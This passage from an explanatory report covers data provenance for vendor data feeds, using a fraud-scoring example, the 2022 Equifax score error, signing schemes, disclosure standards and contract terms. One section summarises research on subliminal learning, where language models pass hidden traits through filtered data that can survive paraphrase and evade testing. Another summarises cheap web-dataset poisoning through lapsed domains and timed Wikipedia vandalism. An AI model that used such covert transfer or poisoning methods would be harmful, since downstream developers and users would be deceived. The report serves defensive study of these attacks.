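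A false report about one region can change the ranks of regions that had no false report. If one region's average falls from 5.0 to 4.0, every region with an average between those figures moves up a place in the ranking by risk. A shop that receives only the ranks can't tell which regions those are. A score from a trained model is even harder to correct. If B had trained its scoring model on false device histories, any score from that model might be wrong, and B would have to retrain the model and score the devices again. In all these cases, the correction requires the raw data, which the vendor has and the shop does not.

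### Provenance for aggregates

A vendor could in principle send a record with each number that would let the buyer subtract the deleted data. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) works out what such a record has to contain. A provenance polynomial on a row shows whether the row survives a deletion, but not how the numbers in it change. In the paper's example, three employees of a department earn 20, 10 and 15, a total of 45, and the department's row has the polynomial *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃. Deleting the third employee leaves *p*₁ + *p*₂, which shows that the department still has employees, but not that the total should now be 30.

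A database could store a separate total for every possible set of remaining employees. Three employees would need seven totals, ten would need 1,023, and a hundred would need about 10³⁰. Amsterdamer and colleagues avoid this by attaching the tags to the value:

*p*₁⊗20 + *p*₂⊗10 + *p*₃⊗15.

The symbol ⊗ pairs each number with its tag. Setting a tag to 1 keeps its number, and setting it to 0 drops the number. Setting *p*₃ to 0 gives 30. The expression needs only one term per employee.

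The method covers operations whose result doesn't depend on the order or grouping of the numbers, such as sums, products, minimums and maximums. An average isn't one of them, but C could record the total and the count separately. Setting the false report's tag to 0 then makes the total 36 and the count 9, which gives 4.0 again. A median can't be split into such operations.

Vendors often compute further results from an aggregate. If C labels a region "high risk" when its index exceeds 4.5, whether the label applies depends on the values later given to the tags. Amsterdamer and colleagues therefore store the comparison itself as a new tag and evaluate it once those values are known. Removing the false report would then remove C's label too. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) handles such conditions without adding operations to the algebra, and lists ProvSQL, the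 PostgreSQL add-on, as its software.

Vendors rarely share these records, because the full expression contains every raw value. C sells an index of fraud reports, and a buyer with the expression would have the underlying ratings. Licences may also forbid C to share them. Cesarano and Monperrus add that organisations have no common protocol for exchanging lineage records. C could disclose less by giving a total and a count for each source. The shop could then subtract one source's share without seeing individual reports, although the total for a source that supplied only one report would reveal it. This would work for averages, but not for medians or model scores.

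### Changes inside the vendor

Suppose that on 1 May, C switches from a 90-day average of B's scores to a 30-day average. The field keeps its name and scale, so the schema version in the shop's stamp stays the same. The shop may see the index jump, but the cause could as easily be tampering or a real wave of fraud. The switch would also make B's last false scores drop out of the index after 19 May, so the June training set would contain about 261,000 affected index values instead of 300,000. The shop can't work this out unless it knows about the switch.

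Restated history is also hard to interpret. If C sends a revised file on 12 June, a shop that kept the original can list every value that changed. But a value may have changed because C removed a false report, received a late one or improved its formula. The list may also be far too long. Suppose C scales its index so that the average of 100 regions is always 100, and every region starts at the same level. If removing one false report lowers one region's underlying average from 5.0 to 4.0, the other 99 index values rise from 100 to 100.2, so every value in the file changes. An unchanged value may still have included a false report, because rounding can hide the correction. Removing a single 14 from 1,000 reports moves an average of 5.000 to 4.991, which C would still publish as 5.0.

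Vendors also have to decide which records refer to the same person, device or debt. A wrong match can attach a false report to somebody else, and a missed match can bring back data the vendor had already deleted. CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) describes how this happened at Equifax. When a consumer successfully disputed an item, Equifax usually hid it and kept a trace to prevent its return, but sometimes deleted it without keeping a trace. Even when a trace existed, Equifax blocked a new record only if certain fields matched exactly or almost exactly, so the same debt could return when another company reported it, for instance after a debt collector bought it. Some companies' batch files also overwrote information that Equifax had corrected. A buyer that receives a correction therefore needs to check later deliveries for the same error, possibly under a different source.

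### Two vendors with one source

A buyer who compares vendors to catch errors can rely on their agreement only if their errors are independent. Suppose a fourth vendor, D, also sells a regional index, and C and D are each wrong for 5% of regions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong for only 0.25% of regions. If both buy from B, and B's data accounts for four of those five percentage points, both are wrong for about 4% of regions, 16 times as many. They would usually be wrong in the same direction too, so the comparison would seem to confirm the error.

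The shop can't tell from the indices alone that C and D share a source. It may notice if both are wrong about the same regions much more often than chance would explain, but it can only check this in regions where it already knows the right answer.

### The Equifax case of 2022

The Equifax fault affected derived data, not the credit reports behind it. The CFPB traced it to test code that Equifax put into live use on 17 March 2022. The affected server calculated attributes, which are summary facts about a borrower's history, and scoring models such as FICO's turned these into scores. Attributes that should have depended on the current date were calculated from a fixed date instead. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* gives the age of a borrower's oldest account as an example. If the fixed date had been 1 January 2022, an account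 opened on 1 January 2020 would have counted as 24 months old on 1 April 2022, when it was actually 27 months old.

The error reached lenders by several routes. Fannie Mae, which buys many US mortgages from lenders, issued a notice, *Equifax Coding Error* (2022), warning lenders that had bought data either directly from Equifax or through a reseller. A lender that compared data from the two sources might have found that they matched exactly, and so missed the error. Equifax also sold some of the incorrect attributes on their own, and the CFPB points out that scores other companies based on them may have been wrong too.

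The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Henry Obtains $485,000 from Equifax* (2024) dates Equifax's discovery of the fault to March, while *Open Letter from Mark Begor*, by Equifax's chief executive, dates it to April. Sources also disagree about when the fault ended because, according to the Attorney General's office, Equifax partly fixed it on 6 April and finished by 8 April. Lenders received their first warnings in May. Until then, they had no particular reason to doubt the scores, which were plausible numbers in the usual format.

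After the warning, a lender with good records could list every application that had used an Equifax score in those weeks. A lender that also held the full credit reports could have recalculated attributes such as account age from the dates in them. But it could not tell which scores were wrong or what they should have been, because it didn't have the scoring formula. In its notice, Fannie Mae told lenders to work with Equifax and their report providers to find the affected loans. Its second letter, *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022), required corrected scores to come from Equifax or a report provider. For some loans it had already bought, Fannie Mae asked lenders for the original report and score together with evidence for the corrected score, so a lender that had overwritten the originals could not have fully complied.

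The size of the problem varied between lenders. The lawmakers' letter (U.S. Senate, 2022) cites a big bank where 18% of applicants had wrong scores, with an average change of 8 points. Two credit bureaus' scores for the same person can easily differ by that much, so comparing bureaus would probably not have exposed the fault. According to the letter, in August, four months after the fix, lenders were still trying to find out who had been affected.

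Equifax could calculate how far each score had moved, but only lenders knew their own rules and decisions, so counting the changed decisions required information from both. On 17 August Crabtree (2022), the Equifax executive responsible for mortgages, wrote to customers of Equifax's resellers that the company had supplied detailed reports on request and was eager to see their analyses. Lenders had to provide information about their impact assessments to claim reimbursement for price adjustments on mortgages. The need to combine this information helps explain why the published figures, such as Pennsylvania's count of about 51,000 residents, mostly describe shifts in scores and not changed decisions.

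### Data generated by other models

Vendors can also sell data that a language model wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that such data can pass on a trait that no reader could find in it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and have it continue lists of numbers.
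2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. Train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists without the instruction.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' filter removed 23% to 38% of the lists, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The effect also appeared with code and written reasoning.

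In the original subliminal learning experiments, a trait passed from teacher to student only if both started from the same model or from models that behaved alike. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers the explanation that an instruction to the teacher shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's output shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. Other models represent concepts differently, so training them on the same output should not produce the same shift.

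Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depended on how they trained the student. It occurred when they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9%.

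More recent work shows that these conditions are not strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found much weaker transfer between small models that differed in starting parameters, training data, size or architecture. They counted a run as a success if the student favoured the animal more than every control student did. With identical models, 97% of runs succeeded, and the median rise in the animal's probability among them was 35.3 percentage points. With different architectures, 14% succeeded and the median rise was 2.5 points. They also produced the effect while training all the parameters. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that full training usually prevents transfer, but that penalties meant to limit how much a model changes can bring it back. More data also strengthened transfer.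 Training a different model from the vendor's therefore reduces a buyer's risk without eliminating it.

Scrambling the data is an uncertain remedy. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. But Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher used each one. Between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in three versions of one small model, and between 5% and 36% remained in four larger models. Shuffling doesn't change how often each number occurs, so it would leave this part of the signal in place.

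Testing the trained model may also miss the trait. Vo and colleagues trained a chain of ten models, each a fresh copy of the same base model trained on numbers generated by the previous one. The first teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the next generation in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed the shift. Examining the data may be easier. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method that recovers a description of the hidden trait from the training data. The work includes preference data (pairs of better and worse answers), through which hidden traits can reach different student models.

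In data like this, no individual row is false, so the identified fraction α is no longer meaningful. A buyer that learns a teacher model was bad has to withdraw everything that model generated, and can do so only if the vendor recorded which model produced each row. The shop faces little risk because its fraud model isn't derived from any vendor's model. The risk is greater for a company that fine-tunes a public language model on text from a vendor that used the same model.

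### What the buyer can still check

Keeping every delivery as it arrived exposes restatements, but it can't recover anything that the vendor combined or discarded before sending the data.

A buyer can catch common errors by checking a small random sample, provided it can find out the true values. If 12% of a lender's files in 2022 contained a wrong account age, a random sample of 25 would have had a 96% chance of including at least one, which the lender could have found by recalculating the ages from the full reports. If only one file in 1,000 were wrong, the lender would need to check about 3,000 for a similar chance. The CFPB found that Equifax, as a buyer, did not meaningfully test the bankruptcy data it got from an outside vendor, although court records were cheap and readily available. The shop could test A's location data on devices in its own offices, but it can't check C's index this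 way because nobody can observe a region's index directly.

The shop can instead compare C's index with one from another vendor, D. This works best for detecting sudden changes, because the two indices may always differ in level. If C's index jumps and D's does not, the shop has a reason to ask C about its methods. Even if neither jumps, both may rely on the same bad source.

Fallback models have a similar weakness. The one the shop trained without B's features still uses C's index, so the same incident could contaminate it. A safe fallback for B would also have to exclude C, leaving only A's features and the shop's own records.

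The shop can also withdraw C's index for the whole period that the false scores could have affected. With a 90-day average, it would withdraw 300,000 values from the June training set, a quarter of the column. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General gave lenders similarly broad advice, urging them to review all loans from March and April 2022 after a fault that had lasted about three weeks. But to choose the dates, the shop needs C to tell it whether the index uses B's scores and how many days it averages over.

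## What signatures, disclosure standards and contracts can add

C may refuse to tell the shop whether its index uses B's scores, or may give an answer that the shop can't check. Cryptography can help with checking by proving that a vendor sent a particular value and that nobody has changed it since. The shop needs a contract or a law to make the vendor answer.

### Signing a delivery of four scores

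To sign a message digitally, B computes a signature from it with a private key that B keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message, but can't produce a new signature. B could sign every score separately, or arrange a delivery in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes pair by pair until only one is left, and sign that last hash.

Suppose a delivery contains the scores 0.12, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.81. As a toy example, treat them as the whole numbers 12, 45, 30 and 81, and let the hash of two numbers *x* and *y* be the last two digits of 3*x* + 7*y*:

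- 12 and 45 give 36 + 315 = 351, so 51.
- 30 and 81 give 90 + 567 = 657, so 57.
- 51 and 57 give 153 + 399 = 552, so 52.

B signs the final number, 52, called the root. If someone later changes 0.81 to 0.12, the second pair gives 74 and the root becomes 71, which doesn't match B's signature. With this toy hash, a forger could easily find other scores that also lead to 52, but nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result for a real hash function such as SHA-256.

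The tree also lets the shop prove one score without handing over the rest. To show an auditor that B sent 0.30, the shop supplies 30, its neighbour 81 and the other pair's result, 51. The auditor recomputes 57 and then 52, and checks the signature. In a real tree the scores are hashed first, so the proof contains the neighbour's hash instead of its score. For a day's 2,000 scores, a proof needs 11 hashes, or 352 bytes. But a score with two decimals has only 101 possible values, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. B should add a random number to each record before hashing it to prevent this.

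This structure also eases the conflict between fixed snapshots and erasure requests. The shop can delete a customer's record and keep only its hash, and the rest of the delivery can still be checked against B's signature. It should delete the random number too, so that nobody can test guesses against the hash.

### Signing whole datasets

VAMP, a system by Stokes and colleagues, gives every dataset, program and model a manifest, which is a signed file containing the object's hashes. Before training, the buyer checks each signature and recomputes the hashes. Certificates tie each public key to a named organisation, as they do for websites.

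A manifest can also link to the manifests of the objects used to make its own object. If C's manifests linked to those of B's deliveries, the shop could identify which index files used the false scores without seeing any fraud reports. It still wouldn't know how much the false scores had changed each index value.

VAMP can also record manifests in a shared ledger. A signature alone doesn't prove when someone made it, because signers control their own clocks. The ledger preserves the order of publication, so B could not later pass off a corrected file as the original from 3 April. Stokes and colleagues describe a working implementation but do not report testing it against an attack.

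C2PA, a standards group best known for provenance labels on images, takes a similar approach in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. A dataset's manifest lists each file as an "ingredient" with a hash. Ordinary data files have no place for a manifest, so it can go in a separate file alongside them. A fine-tuned model's manifest lists the base model and the new training data as ingredients. If developers filled in these manifests, anyone tracing a model's ancestry could do much of the work by following links.

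### What hashes catch

Web datasets show the benefits and drawbacks of hashes. Many of them, like LAION-5B, contain only links and captions, so each user downloads the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that an address may have a new owner by then. When a domain name lapses, an attacker can buy it and supply new images for the old captions. For each dataset they priced, an attacker could spend less than $60 a year to control at least 0.01% of the images, enough for some known attacks. The researchers bought some lapsed domains and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

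If the list includes a hash of each original image, the download software can discard any image that doesn't match. Only two of the datasets had such hashes, both of them small collections of faces, and most download software ignored them. Strict matching would also have forced a buyer of one dataset to discard 62% of the images still online in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images collected in 2018, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of the others had probably only been resized or compressed again, but a mismatch doesn't show whether the change was harmful. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one.

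When a vendor legitimately corrects old data, the corrected version no longer matches the original hash. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends that the original data be signed and that whoever revises it sign the revision too. The buyer can then keep both versions and see who made the change.

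Carlini and colleagues also studied an attack that hashes can't detect. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and they could usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied, so an attacker could vandalise it just before. They estimated that 6.5% of English articles were open to this. The hash would still match because it would be computed from the vandalised snapshot. Holding each snapshot back for a day would give editors time to undo most of the vandalism, but a one-day delay would have been too short for the shop, which learned about B's false scores 101 days after the first one arrived.

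### Valid signatures on false scores

Whether a signature would have exposed the tampering at B depends on where the intruder was.

| What the intruder altered | Would the signature check fail? |
|---|---|
| Scores on their way to the shop | Yes |
| Scores in the shop's own storage | Yes, if the shop kept B's signatures |
| Signed scores waiting on B's delivery server | Yes |
| B's device histories or scoring software | No |
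| Anything, using B's stolen private key | No |

If the intruder changed the device histories, B's own software would have computed false scores and signed them. The wrong credit scores that Equifax sent out in 2022 would also have passed a signature check. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that when software signs a record of how a model was trained, the buyer has to trust whoever vouches for the file instead of the file itself. An attacker who takes over that party's systems can produce valid records for a poisoned model. The NSA likewise warns in its guidance that signed provenance data can't by itself show whether content is true.

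Signatures still narrow the search. If all of B's signatures are valid, the shop can rule out tampering in its own storage or on the network, and B can't claim that the shop altered the scores. The earlier B signs the scores, the more places the shop can rule out. For example, the shop could detect changes made by an intruder on the delivery server if the scoring software had signed the scores, but not if the delivery server had.

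Recomputing a result gives stronger evidence than a signature. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest separating pipeline steps that always give the same result from steps, such as training, that don't. Another party can rerun the first kind and compare the results by hash. C's averaging is of this kind, so an auditor with access to C's inputs could recompute the index and compare it with the signed file. That would catch a coding error or an altered formula, but not a false score from B.

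### What disclosure schemes would reveal

The most ambitious attempt at a common format for describing data comes from the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies. According to IAPP's *Leading corporations proposed data provenance standards aims to enhance quality of AI*, 19 companies backed its proposed standards. Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the eight areas they cover: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. The technical standards body OASIS has been turning them into a formal specification. Its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened the first draft, dated 7 May, to public review until 12 June.

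The shop needs the source and lineage entries from C. But CMS Critic's *Can You Trust Your AI Data* reports that the alliance's standards describe a dataset as a whole, not its rows or tables. An entry might show that C uses B's scores, but not that the index for 30 April includes scores from 20 April.

SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, and both now allow entries for datasets. SPDX 3.0 added a dataset profile with fields for how the data is collected, processed and updated. CycloneDX can record a dataset's contents and owner, and a component's ancestors. A vendor could use either format to state that one dataset came from another, but could also leave those fields blank. According to C2PA, files in an older version of SPDX, 2.3, are unsigned, so an attacker who alters a listed file can also alter its checksum.

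The NSA's guidance suggests that buyers consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that their systems are free from *known* compromised data. B could have signed this honestly on any day before it discovered the intruder. The guidance is also voluntary, and CPO Magazine calls some of it impractical for the largest models, particularly the advice to screen all data on arrival. Screening is more realistic for a small system like the shop's.

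| Scheme | What it describes | What the shop could learn about C's index |
|---|---|---|
| Data Provenance Standards | A whole dataset | That B is a source |
| SPDX or CycloneDX entry | A dataset or file | That the index derives from B's data, if C says so |
| C2PA manifest | A file | Which of B's files went into each index file |
| Supplier certification | A supplier's systems | That C knows of no bad data |

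Only the C2PA manifest would give the shop enough detail to work out which index values to withdraw, and only if C made one for every index file. Even then, the shop would need to know which days each of B's files covered.

### What the law asks for

Existing law mostly puts the duty on the buyer. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage their training data properly, including tracking how it was collected and where it came from. The Act counts systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud, so a lender's model would probably be covered and the shop's would not. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for systems such as credit scoring, to December 2027 at the latest, so a lender has to check which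 date applies.

The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. However, the Act protects suppliers' trade secrets, and it is less clear whether a data feed counts as a component.

In their 2011 guidance on models, SR 11-7, US regulators told banks to apply the same principles to vendors' models as to their own, and to seek information about the data behind the vendors' models. If a vendor withheld the details of its code, the bank should rely more on testing. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial companies since January 2025, is more specific about contracts. It covers data services that a supplier provides electronically on a continuing basis. The supplier must help with an incident free of charge or at a price agreed in advance.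 If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also set notice periods and give the buyer a right to audit.

### Whether disclosure should be compulsory

The best argument for compelling vendors to disclose facts about their data is that the people harmed by bad data often have no contract with the vendor. A borrower who is refused a loan because of a wrong score can't negotiate with the company that supplied the lender's data. Lenders have limited leverage too, since the United States has only three national credit bureaus. Cesarano and Monperrus expect that pressure from regulators or contracts will eventually be needed to make vendors disclose certain facts.

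Vendors' objections differ in strength. C's licence from B may forbid it to name B, but B could waive that clause for incidents. C's formula may be a trade secret, but the shop needs only the sources and the number of days in the average. Fear of lawsuits is harder to answer, because a claimant can use an early, candid notice as evidence. This gives vendors a reason to keep quiet, which makes voluntary notices less reliable.

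Public lists of sources can also help attackers. The attacker described by Carlini and colleagues needed only the published list of addresses. Similarly, anyone who knew that several fraud indices relied on B would know that one intrusion there could corrupt them all. A duty to tell affected buyers the dates, fields and upstream sources involved in an incident seems easier to defend than a duty to publish everything in advance, and it would give the shop most of what it needs.

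### Proving a source without publishing it

Cesarano and Monperrus want vendors to exchange signed claims about their sources that reveal as little as possible. One way to do this is with a Merkle tree. Each day, C could build a tree from the identifiers of all the deliveries behind its index, with a random number added to each, and send buyers only the signed root, which reveals nothing about the sources. When B reported its tampering, C would disclose the entries for B's deliveries. The shop could check them against the roots it already held, so C could not rewrite the list after the incident.

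C could also prove that it had *not* used a delivery if it sorted the list first. If deliveries 4471 and 4480 are next to each other in the sorted tree, 4475 isn't in it. Neither proof shows that the list was complete, because C could have left B out from the start. To check that, an auditor would have to compare the list with C's invoices and its records of incoming data.

The scheme also depends on B and its customers using the same identifiers. B answers the shop's queries and C's queries separately, so the two never receive the same file. B would need to attach a common label to both sets of answers, such as the version of its device histories on that day.

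### Terms that matter in an incident

A contract can require these things directly. The notice period should start at the vendor's first reasonable suspicion, not at the end of its investigation. Suppose B had suspected an intrusion on 21 April and had been required to warn its customers within three days. If the shop had then restored its 1 March model on 24 April, about 140,000 decisions would have been affected instead of 293,000, and no false scores would have entered the May training set. Earlier notice also means more false alarms, but these do little harm if the shop has a fallback model ready.

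Vendors also need to pass warnings down the chain quickly. If C may wait 30 days before passing on B's warning, the shop could keep using a contaminated index for a month after B's other customers have stopped using B's scores. C's contract should therefore require it to forward any supplier's warning within a few days.

| Term | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Batch identifiers | A label on each record for the delivery, the software version and the server that produced it |
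| Dates in a notice | Whether they are event times or arrival times |
| Corrected history | The values that the vendor would have given on each date, in a separate file, with a reason for each change |
| Changes of method | Advance warning, and access to the old version for a fixed period |
| Audit | An independent auditor who can recompute a sample from the raw data |
| Retention | A right to keep deliveries for rollback, including after the contract ends |

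If vendors gave a reason for each change, the shop could tell whether a vendor had removed a false report or improved its formula. Access to the old version matters most for vendors that answer queries. For these, Cesarano and Monperrus propose contracts, backed by hashes, that hold the vendor to a fixed version.

The shop should retain vendor data for the length of its training window plus the longest delay it expects before someone finds an error. With a 12-month window and a delay of 34 months, as with Equifax's duplicated debts, that comes to nearly four years. Some licences don't allow this. MaxMind's licence for its free GeoLite2 location databases, for example, has required users to destroy old versions within 30 days of an update. A shop that followed such a licence could not look up in June what the database had contained in March, although it might still have the values it had copied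 into its own orders.

### What vendors agree to in practice

Negotiated data contracts are rarely public, so the evidence is thin and mostly indirect. Vendors and dataset owners seem willing to provide proofs that are easy to produce and reveal nothing about their sources. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of the datasets they had studied, six of the datasets gained SHA-256 hashes. But three others released after the paper first appeared had none. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study that found provenance information on Hugging Face was often incomplete and rarely signed.

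Support for the Data & Trust Alliance's standards comes largely from companies that want better records of the data they use. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) concerns IBM's own data governance, and OASIS reports that Hugging Face's model descriptions now include the alliance's framework. Neither is an example of a data vendor naming its suppliers to a customer. Equifax gave lenders detailed reports on request in 2022, but lenders received their first warnings weeks after the fault ended.

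A large bank may be able to negotiate all of these terms, but a small shop will usually have to accept the vendor's standard contract. The shop can still partly protect itself by hashing every delivery on arrival and having an independent service timestamp the hash. This proves what the shop held and when, but not who sent it. Before signing, the shop can also ask C whether its index uses B's scores and, if so, over how many days. If C won't answer, the shop should assume that an incident at B also affects C.
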